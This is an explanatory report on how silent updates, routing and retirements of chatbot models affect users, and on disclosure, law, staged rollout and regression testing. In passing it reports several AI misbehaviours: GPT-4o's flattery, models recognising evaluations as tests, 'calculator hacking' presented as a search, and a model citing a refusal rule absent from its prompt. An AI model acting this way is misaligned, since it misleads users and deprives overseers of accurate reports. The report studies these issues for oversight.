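ChatGPT is a general assistant, but some of its users reacted much as Replika's had. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o for most users. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, which it did on February 13. By then, it said, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. If that figure includes free users, it may understate the model's popularity among people who had access. Some people were already building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

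*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it, such as for work. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. Others objected mainly to losing the choice of model.

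A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), found a similar mix of reasons. It used GPT-4o mini to classify 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Some posts gave two reasons.

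Neither study measures how many ChatGPT users felt this way, because both include only people who used a campaign's hashtag. Lai's sample of posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270.

The withdrawal was public, but ChatGPT had also been routing GPT-4o users' sensitive conversations to other models, which was less visible. On September 27, 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that this could happen mid-chat, whichever model the user had selected. Users who felt that GPT-4o had suddenly become a different model could therefore have been right.

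Many protesters said the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an AI judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

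These scores are weak evidence that the users were wrong. Keeman and Keeman tested the models through the API with their own system prompt, and they used GPT-5-mini rather than the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o for subscribers. The judge also gave all three models nearly full marks for empathy, which left little room to tell them apart. People who missed GPT-4o's warmth may have noticed a real difference in style that the scores didn't capture.

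### A more accurate model and a worse team

People also learn when to trust a model, and an update can make that knowledge outdated. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). They paid online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. The workers could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the correct answer themselves, which earned nothing because of the time it took.

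Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern that players could learn. For example, it might get every blue square wrong. After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers updated Marvin to be right 85% of the time. In one group, it still made the same kind of mistake. In another, it got only some of the objects it had previously missed wrong, such as small blue squares. In a third, it began making mistakes on objects it used to get right.

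In a simplified example, 20 of 100 objects are blue squares. An experienced player checks the blue squares and accepts Marvin's other answers, while a careless player accepts every answer.

| Version of Marvin | Mistakes | Experienced player earns | Careless player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | All 20 blue squares | $3.20 | $0.00 |
| New, compatible | 15 of the blue squares | $3.20 | $1.00 |
| New, incompatible | 15 objects that are not blue squares | $0.20 | $1.00 |

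After the incompatible update, the experienced player accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, earning $2.60 and losing $2.40. The player also wastes time checking 20 blue squares that Marvin now gets right. The experienced player now earns less than the careless one because they still rely on what they learned about the old Marvin.

The workers could learn the new pattern as they played, so their losses were smaller than in this example. Even so, Bansal and colleagues found that teams with the incompatible update did worse than teams whose Marvin had never improved, while teams with the compatible update did better.

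To see how often retraining creates new mistakes, the researchers calculated a compatibility score:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both the old and new models get right}}{\text{cases that the old model gets right}}$$

Researchers trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. The models trained on more data performed better overall, but they were correct on only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old models got right (compatibility scores of 0.40 to 0.76). The increase in training data was drastic, so smaller updates may be less disruptive. Developers can also train a new model to avoid errors on cases the old one got right.

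The game gave players immediate feedback on every decision. A doctor or programmer may not discover an AI's mistake for weeks, which gives them much less chance to adjust after a silent update.

### How well people detect a change

Users reported several problems that companies later confirmed. They complained about GPT-4o's flattery almost immediately, and about Claude's problems in August 2025 before Anthropic had identified them. But we can't infer from these cases how often users suspect an update when nothing has changed, because companies rarely publish post-mortems of false alarms.

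Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, measured false alarms directly. They asked 252 people to identify faces in American Civil War photographs with a search tool that used one of two face-recognition models, chosen at random for each search. After every search but the first, participants said whether the model had changed since the previous one. Of their 1,764 answers, 48.9% were correct, about the rate expected from guessing.

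In a study by Mohanty and colleagues, participants said the model had changed 57% of the time when it had and 62% of the time when it hadn't. On these figures, one person's report of a change is no evidence that the model changed. This was despite a large difference between the models, with the old one returning an average of 378 results per search and the new one 20. Participants relied mainly on how accurate the results seemed, which could vary with the photograph as well as the model.

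Regular users of a chatbot may be better at noticing a change than people trying an unfamiliar tool. Many reports of the same odd symptom are much stronger evidence than one person's impression. For instance, dozens of people are unlikely to imagine Thai characters in their English answers in the same week.

The number of complaints is less informative because it also depends on how much people use a model. If one reply in 200 is poor, then on average someone who sends 20 messages a day will see a poor one every ten days, and someone who sends 200 will see one every day. Publicity also affects the number of complaints. #keep4o posts increased rapidly after OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, about two weeks before the model left ChatGPT. In 2023, some enthusiasts took the study of GPT-4's falling prime-number scores as proof of what they had already noticed, according to Scientific American's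 *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

### Rising standards

People's expectations can also rise while a model stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) looks for this in 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors to the website compare answers from two unnamed models, then choose the better answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. The study used only votes on pairs of models with fixed versions, either dated snapshots or models with published weights.

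For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. In 2024, though, people who chose a winner picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. That rate should have changed if one model in a pair had been getting worse.

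People who voted over at least a month also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month, which suggests that the overall trend was not due only to a change in who was voting. The researchers identified voters by internet address, so they may have counted several people as one. Voters who arrived later were harsher from their first vote, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere.

Harder questions could also explain the rise. The data contained no prompt text, so the researchers relied on labels for features such as language and difficulty. Among simple English prompts with a single question, the share still rose by 1.30 points a month. Separate silent updates are an unlikely explanation because 17 of the 18 most frequently judged models showed a significant rise, and the models came from different developers. A hidden change to the serving stack could still have made some answers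 worse.

Rising standards could therefore explain some of the vague complaints that build up over many months, but they can't easily explain a sudden wave. At 1.71 points a month, standards would rise by less than 0.2 points in three days, far too little to account for the reaction to GPT-4o in April 2025.

No published study seems to have tracked complaints about a live chatbot while measuring its performance at the same time. However, Chen, Zheng and Zhu corrected for changing standards by estimating each month's rise in harshness from votes on other models, then subtracting it from the votes on the model they were studying. This cut the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Researchers could do something similar with a live chatbot by asking users to rate its answers alongside those of an unchanged model, without telling them which is which. If only the live chatbot's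 ratings fell, rising standards would be an unlikely explanation.

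## What providers disclose and what the law requires

Users and researchers would not have to work as hard to detect changes to a system if companies always announced them. Companies already publish a lot about their models, including safety evaluations that customers and regulators rely on. But an evaluation is useful only if it describes the system people are using now, and outsiders usually can't check whether it does.

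### The chain of custody

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports an audit of public documentation from 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. The audit looked for a chain of custody. In criminal cases, this is the record police keep of everyone who handles a piece of evidence, so that a court can be confident the laboratory tested the item found at the scene.

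To connect a safety evaluation to the model in use, a company has to name the exact version it tested in the evaluation and use the API to identify the version that answers each request. It also has to explain which changes in behaviour would make it repeat the evaluation or narrow its earlier safety claims. None of the 13 providers did all three.

OpenAI published a 40-page safety report on GPT-5, but developers can't tell which of its results apply to the model they use, even if they record the snapshot behind every answer. The report gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while developers use a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the report doesn't connect these names.

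Anthropic comes closest to identifying the exact model version it tested. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, it says it evaluated the final released snapshot, which has a fixed name in the API. But for some dangerous capabilities, it reports the highest score from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those scores don't describe the product customers use.

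The audit's four small probes of live systems are too few to show how common variation is. One compared copies of DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints, another varied the language of the request within one deployment, and a third repeated a test over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. The fourth looked at answers that steer the user away from a harmful request without refusing it, which a researcher who counts only refusals could mistake for compliance.

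Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard of nine developers suggests that the weak connection between evaluations and live systems is a bigger problem than a lack of evaluations.

| Practice | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Publish safety figures | 7 |
| Compare the safety of successive versions | 6 |
| Document how to select a version that won't change | 5 |
| List the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
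| Flag safety-relevant changes in their changelogs | 2 |
| Name the exact version they evaluated | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
| Let outsiders match an API response to an evaluation | 0 |

One researcher did all the scoring and the other then checked the evidence. The scores measure what companies make public, so a low score doesn't mean a company tests its models poorly. Chatbot users get even less information than developers. None of the seven companies that offer both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was running.

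### Identifiers that change too often

An identifier can also change too often to be useful. OpenAI's older API returns a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that handled the request. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt, with the same settings, to six OpenAI model names. The fixed snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129 different codes, and the most common one appeared in only 10.2% of responses. The most stable snapshot returned 37 different codes.

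This doesn't mean there were 129 versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't explained exactly what the code covers, and some codes may differ only because different groups of servers handled the requests. When Chauvin and colleagues tracked the same snapshot in the second half of 2025, they found no large shift in its behaviour. But an auditor can't tell from a new code whether anything important has changed. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated, and its newer API doesn't include it.

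Companies have also withdrawn some of the features that outsiders use to detect changes. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra doesn't return log probabilities or accept a custom temperature. Recent Claude models also reject custom temperatures, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the setting as removed from the October 2026 version of the API. Log-probability tracking can't work without log probabilities, and the Border Input test needs a temperature close to zero, so the cheapest tests no longer work on some of the most capable models. The companies may have other reasons for the restrictions, such as the fact that log probabilities can help a competitor copy a model.

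Contracts are another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be used against it. Cohere, which had one of the best disclosure scores, explicitly prohibits benchmarking. The other five, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, restrict the use of their services to develop competing products. In July 2025, Anthropic used such a clause to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports listed benchmarking among the reasons.

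### The policies of four companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all offer developers fixed versions of their models, but their naming rules differ. According to *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, Google's stable names usually stay fixed. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed version even though its name has no date. In xAI's 2025 developer documentation, only names with a date were fixed, and a name without one referred to the latest stable version. A developer who assumed that xAI followed Anthropic's rule could test one model and later get another.

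Release notes cover new models and prices better than changes to existing models. OpenAI moved the alias chat-latest to a new model on June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026. Its API changelog recorded each move but did not describe how the new model differed. OpenAI did describe the August update in its announcement for ChatGPT users. Anthropic keeps separate notes for developers (*Claude Platform release notes*) and app users (*Release notes*).

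Retirement notice matters because once a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat a test on it. OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timetable. Preview models may get only two weeks. On October 14, 2026, however, OpenAI gave three months' notice for its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, without giving a reason. A complaint on its community forum that this was less than the required notice appears to be right under the published policy.

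People using ChatGPT get less warning. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before retiring GPT-4o from the app, but later gave 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. An older version of the policy, *Model Deprecations*, set the minimum at six months. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude Opus 3 in 2025 and exactly 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2026. It has also committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Someone could then test an old model again if Anthropic gave them access, but the weights alone wouldn't recreate the filters and instructions that once surrounded it.

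The companies also differ in how much of their system prompts they publish. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the unauthorised edit of May 2025. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec but not ChatGPT's full hidden instructions. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of Claude's core prompt, used in some chats with web search switched off, but Anthropic doesn't publish the versions used in other chats.

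Even partial publication allows outsiders to find changes that the company hasn't pointed out. The programmer Simon Willison keeps a public archive of Claude's prompts and runs a program that checks for changes every day. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The newer one had a long section forbidding Claude to reproduce lyrics, which Willison linked to a recent lawsuit by music publishers. According to an automatic summary, Anthropic had also dropped rules against thanking users for reaching out and against inviting them to keep talking, a change relevant to research on emotional dependence on chatbots.

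The new prompt no longer mentioned the tool that lets Claude end an abusive conversation, yet Claude could still describe detailed rules for using it. It told Willison that those rules came from another block of instructions. Anthropic confirms that some prompts are unpublished, but a model's own account of their contents isn't reliable. *The name is not the model*, a forum post, reports a test in which one version of a model cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule in about a tenth of its refusals, although the rule wasn't in the prompt the tester had sent. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer may have added it to the prompt.

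### OpenAI's promise and its later updates

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations. Its model release notes show how promptly it has announced changes since then.

| Change | Took effect | First appeared in the model release notes |
|---|---|---|
| New version of o4-mini | Less than a week before June 6, 2025 | June 6, when OpenAI withdrew it |
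| Sensitive chats sent to other models | September 2025 | October 3 |
| GPT-5 Instant retrained to respond better to distress | October 3, 2025 | Same day |
| Shorter thinking times in GPT-5.2 Thinking | January 10, 2026 | February 4 |
| More conversational GPT-5.2 Instant | January 22, 2026 | Same day |
| Another cut to Standard thinking time | February 3, 2026 | February 4 |
| New response style for GPT-5.2 Instant | February 10, 2026 | Same day |
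| New follow-up tone for GPT-5.3 Instant | March 16, 2026 | Same day |
| New response style for GPT-5.5 Instant | May 28, 2026 | Same day |

OpenAI has mostly kept its promise for the kind of update that prompted the promise. It announced changes to the Instant models' tone and personality the day it made them. It was slower to announce changes to routing and thinking time, which can alter an answer just as much. It failed more clearly with the o4-mini update, which came about a month after the promise and appeared in the release notes only when OpenAI withdrew it.

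OpenAI has been less consistent about disclosing limitations. When it updated ChatGPT's voice mode in June 2025, it warned that the voice might occasionally drop in sound quality or produce gibberish or noises like advertisements. But none of the notices for the Instant models in the table lists a known limitation. Because this comparison relies on release notes, it can identify updates that OpenAI announced late but not those it never announced.

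The routing of sensitive chats is the most disputed case. In a blog post on September 2, 2025, OpenAI said it would soon send some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. When GPT-4o users noticed the switching later that month, OpenAI's Nick Turley said the switching applied to individual messages and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

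OpenAI's blog post disclosed the plan in advance, but it didn't tell users when the switch had begun or whether it had affected their conversations. OpenAI had a good reason to use a model that it thought would handle distress better. It could still have labelled each reply with the name of the model that wrote it, which would have addressed users' main complaint without explaining how to avoid the switch. OpenAI might reply that its promise covered updates to models, not routing, which changes which model answers, but this distinction makes little difference to users.

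### European law

Two examples help test what the law covers: a personality update like GPT-4o's in April 2025, and a coding assistant that receives a new checkpoint every five hours, or about 1,750 a year.

The EU AI Act of 2024's most detailed rules on changing systems apply to high-risk AI, which includes uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. A company must check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, a process called conformity assessment. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the company did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

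Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the company described them in the first assessment and in its technical documentation. For example, the maker of a hiring tool could plan to retrain it every week on recruiters' decisions. If it documented the planned changes and how it would keep the tool compliant, it would not need a new assessment each week.

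Retraining of this kind can create a feedback loop. If the tool mostly recommends men, recruiters may hire mostly men, and the tool may then learn from those decisions that men are better candidates. Article 15 requires companies to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible in systems that keep learning, and to mitigate any loops that remain.

These rules would probably cover neither example, because a general chatbot and an ordinary coding assistant aren't on the high-risk list. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which for uses such as hiring would last until December 2027 at the latest.

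A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, including the kind behind ChatGPT. Its obligations took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must keep technical documentation up to date and provide it to regulators on request, so a company can document an update fully without telling the public. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms.

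The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a developer's further training as part of the same model's life, so new weights don't necessarily make a new model. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Abraham and Bucknall note that this threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and doesn't address many changes to the serving stack.

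The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives more detail on when a company should assess an update. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires a company to update its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. A material change in capabilities can be such a ground, whether it comes from further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish a full assessment before release. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses.

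The April GPT-4o update would probably not have required a full assessment. The code concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The last category mainly covers deliberate attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers, though it could be argued that flattery also falls under it. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy, so it would not have known that it had a reason to reassess the model.

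Frequent checkpoints are also difficult because small changes can add up. Suppose a company updates its model every five hours and treats a fall of 5 percentage points in refusals of harmful requests as material. If each checkpoint lowers the rate by 0.05 points, no single checkpoint would require a full assessment, but the total would reach the limit after 100 checkpoints, or about three weeks. To notice this, the company would have to compare each checkpoint with the last version it fully assessed, not just with the previous checkpoint. The code also generally requires an updated report every six months for a company's most capable models, but there could be nearly 900 checkpoints in that time.

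### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which includes an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

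The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough for a new report. Companies can adapt the rule to their own methods, but they can also set the threshold. Outsiders can at least compare a company's published criteria with what it does.

A company would probably not treat a change in personality like GPT-4o's as substantial. Even if it did, the required report would focus on basic facts, intended uses and catastrophic risks, so the company could comply without describing the flattery. The law doesn't require a report for every checkpoint. Whether a coding assistant that changes every five hours needed a new report would depend on whether the model was large enough and how the company measured accumulated changes.

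New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments agreed with the legislature brought its disclosure rules close to California's, so it would probably treat both examples much as California's law does. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The shorter deadline applies only to events that meet the law's definition of an incident, and a chatbot becoming too agreeable probably wouldn't.

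### Medical devices approved with future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed process for planned updates. A maker of medical software can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the product. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Congress wrote this system into law in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI software two years later.

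A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes the maker intends. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it, release the update and inform users, and what results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. A modification outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

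In February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff who aren't ultrasound experts capture images of the heart. The authorisation included a plan for later changes. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires the maker to identify the point at which a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and to specify the tests and pass marks for changes within the plan.

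This system would not have covered the GPT-4o update, because ChatGPT in ordinary use isn't a regulated medical device. The system also depends on the developer knowing what to test. If OpenAI had written such a plan for ChatGPT in early 2025, it might have included a warmer tone as a planned change, and the flattering version might still have passed the tests.

Five-hour checkpoints could fit within a plan, since the guidance allows automatic updates, but the maker would have to show that every checkpoint met the agreed standard. This is easier for a program that takes one narrow measurement from a heart scan than for a general assistant that people use for thousands of purposes. The advantage of the FDA's approach is that the company has to set its limits before it sees an attractive result from an A/B test.

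### A proposed rule for changes

Abraham and Bucknall want clearer thresholds than "substantial" or "material" change, and propose three kinds of trigger. A significant change in dangerous capabilities or refusals would lead to a full re-evaluation. A measurable change in behaviour over a large set of prompts would require new documentation. A company would also have to log any change to components such as the system prompt, filters or routing, and disclose it within a fixed period.

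Under this proposal, OpenAI would have had to disclose the start of its September 2025 routing even if the model's weights hadn't changed. The GPT-4o update might also have required new documentation if the prompts included conversations that invite flattery. The proposal doesn't set the thresholds. Companies could also learn to keep their scores steady on the official prompts while behaviour changed on other prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the official prompts regularly or letting approved outsiders use secret ones.

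They also propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or auditing. Without it, a company could disclose a change and then use its terms of service to stop others from measuring the effects.

### The case against fuller disclosure

Detailed notices can help attackers. If a company announces that it has loosened a filter because it was blocking chemistry homework, people looking for dangerous information will know where to try. A notice that describes a newly fixed weakness can also help them attack services that haven't fixed it yet. These are good reasons to withhold or delay some details, but weaker reasons to hide the fact that a filter changed. California's law takes this middle course by allowing companies to redact their published documents to protect security, public safety or trade secrets, provided they explain the redactions as far as they safely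 can.

Commercial secrecy is also a reasonable concern, because competitors could learn from a full account of how a company routes requests or saves computing power. Still, some providers disclose more than others without obvious harm to their business. For example, Together AI publishes the numerical precision of the open models it hosts, and Anthropic publishes part of Claude's prompt.

A company that notified users of every five-hour checkpoint would soon teach most of them to ignore the important notices. Software can read a log instead, though only two of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied had a machine-readable changelog. Even so, Willison's archive shows how one interested person can follow small edits and explain the important ones to others. Businesses could use the same information to decide when to test again. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) recommends that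 they record which model answered each request and treat a redirected name or a changed fingerprint as a reason for a new audit.

A slow disclosure process could also delay urgent repairs. If OpenAI's late-night prompt edit to curb GPT-4o's flattery had needed a regulator's approval, the delay would have helped no one. This is a strong argument against requiring permission for every change, but a much weaker one against requiring a short notice when the change is made or soon afterwards.

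Companies could avoid many of these problems by giving each version an identifier, even if they don't describe its contents. The hosting company Replicate already does this for its deployments with a hash, a short code calculated from the files. If a file changes, the code changes, so a researcher can check whether a later deployment is identical to the one they tested. They can't tell from the hash what changed or whether the change was an improvement.

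A company that runs a closed model would need a way to prove that the identifier matched the system answering the request. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest running the model inside secure hardware that measures the weights and configuration at startup. The hardware would then sign each answer with a key tied to that measurement, and an auditor could verify the signature without seeing the weights. This would be expensive to set up and require the company's cooperation, and a company that controlled the whole verification system could still cheat.

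Identifiers have drawbacks. An identifier could reveal to users that they are in an A/B test, which might affect how they rate the answers. Identifiers could also change so often that they become as uninformative as OpenAI's fingerprints. A provider could reduce that problem by using separate identifiers for the weights, the prompt, the filters and the hardware, so that users wouldn't mistake a move to another server for a new model.

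With such an identifier, a researcher who had tested GPT-4o on April 23, 2025, could have seen within days that the results came from an older version. The identifier would not have shown that the model had become more flattering.

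## Staged rollout, regression testing and rollback

A company has a better chance of limiting the damage from a faulty update before it announces the update, while only a few people have the new version and the old one is still running. By the time of the announcement, it has usually decided to release the update.

### From candidate to full release

A cautious company runs several checks on an update before starting a staged rollout. Staged rollout comes from ordinary software, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have done little formal work on how well it carries over to models whose incoming data keeps changing.

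Engineers start with an offline comparison, giving the old and new versions the same stored questions. This catches a lost skill or a weakened refusal only if the company has a test for it. A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified almost all the material from some standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

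In shadow running, the company copies live requests to the new version while the old one keeps answering users. Engineers record the new version's answers, but nobody acts on them. This shows whether the new version can handle real requests accurately and at an acceptable speed and cost. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests shadow running for high-risk uses such as medicine, because a wrong answer from the new version can't harm a patient. The method can't show how users react to the new answers, because users never see them.

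OpenAI has developed a similar method that uses stored conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the candidate model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

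The simulation was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming every rate would match the previous model's. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulated environment and the real service, which engineers may be able to reduce.

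Next, employees use the new version for their own work. They may spend hours on one task and find faults that short tests miss, but they are a small and unusually skilled group. Opt-in testing adds volunteers, who expect problems and tend to report them. But volunteers are often enthusiasts, so the company may still learn little about how the new version works for people who are ill, very young or new to AI.

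The company then gives the update to a small random share of users, a step often called a canary release. This can catch faults that appear only in unusual requests or in the way people respond. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a canary release that sends about 10% of traffic to the new model and automatically returns to the old one if the measurements get worse. Users of the old and new models need to be compared over the same period, because behaviour varies even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than they changed when the next model arrived, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

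During a waiting period, the company holds that share steady for several days. Some faults take time to appear, as the Claude Code bug in idle sessions did. Anthropic has since promised to use waiting periods. The wait also gives users time to discover that a confident answer was wrong.

Full release exposes faults that were too rare to show up in the trial or that appear only when the servers are busy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that developers of safety-critical systems move to full release only after testing both their monitoring and their rollback.

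### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a company checks 10,000 trial conversations and finds no serious failures. If each conversation has the same independent probability *p* of a failure, the chance of such a clean result is

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}$$

A trial of 10,000 conversations has a 5% chance of being clean when the real rate *p* is about 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate the chance is below 5%, so statisticians call 3 in 10,000 the 95% upper bound. For a clean trial of *n* conversations, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

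*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures after release by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. At 100 million conversations a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 30,000 failures daily. The trial can't rule out that many, though the real number could be zero.

| Trial conversations without a failure | 95% upper bound | Daily failures the trial can't rule out |
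|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 3 |

A test with 1% of users would supply about a million conversations a day, so reaching the last row would take 100 days. Even then, the calculation is valid only if the company recognises every failure and the trial resembles later use. If its automatic checks find only half the failures, the upper bound doubles.

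OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, such behaviour could still occur up to 500 times a day. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10% chance of including one. Companies still need red teaming to find rare failures.

Detecting an increase in a rare harm takes even more data. If an update doubled the rate from 10 to 20 cases per million conversations, the company would need about 2.4 million conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

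Engineers can also approve a bad update by checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated this with a test meant to pass a borderline update no more than 5% of the time. When they recalculated the result after every five samples, it passed 33% of such updates. Statistical methods designed for repeated checking avoid this problem but need slightly more samples. To show that an update changed no more than 2% of the answers it was supposed to leave alone, one such method needed 172 samples without a change, compared with a theoretical minimum of 149.

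### Faults that improve the score

A larger trial won't expose a fault that improves the measure the company uses to judge success. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well in its A/B test because users liked it. Suppose people prefer a flattering reply to a candid one in 52% of comparisons. A test with 10,000 votes has about a 98% chance of detecting that preference, and a million votes would make detection practically certain. Larger tests would therefore give the company a stronger reason to release the flattering model.

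Automatic rollback wouldn't help either, because the score would be rising. The company needs other measures that can stop a release even if users are happy. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists leaks of private information and unusual patterns of tool use as possible triggers for a rollback. To check for flattery, a tester could submit the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and see whether the model's verdict changes.

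### Correct answers lost in an update

In ordinary software, engineers rerun cases that the program has handled correctly after every change, and a single failure usually means a bug. This regression testing is harder for language models because almost every update loses some correct answers while gaining others. One team interviewed for *Zeno* (2023) had a product that needed to detect words like "um", and had to switch from Google's speech-to-text service to Amazon's after an update stopped Google's from detecting them.

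Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied such losses in toxicity detection. They had five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models label online comments and discussions from GitHub as toxic or non-toxic, using four different prompts. They treated each pair of an older and a newer model as a possible update. Overall, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong. Even updates that raised average accuracy almost always made at least one correct answer wrong.

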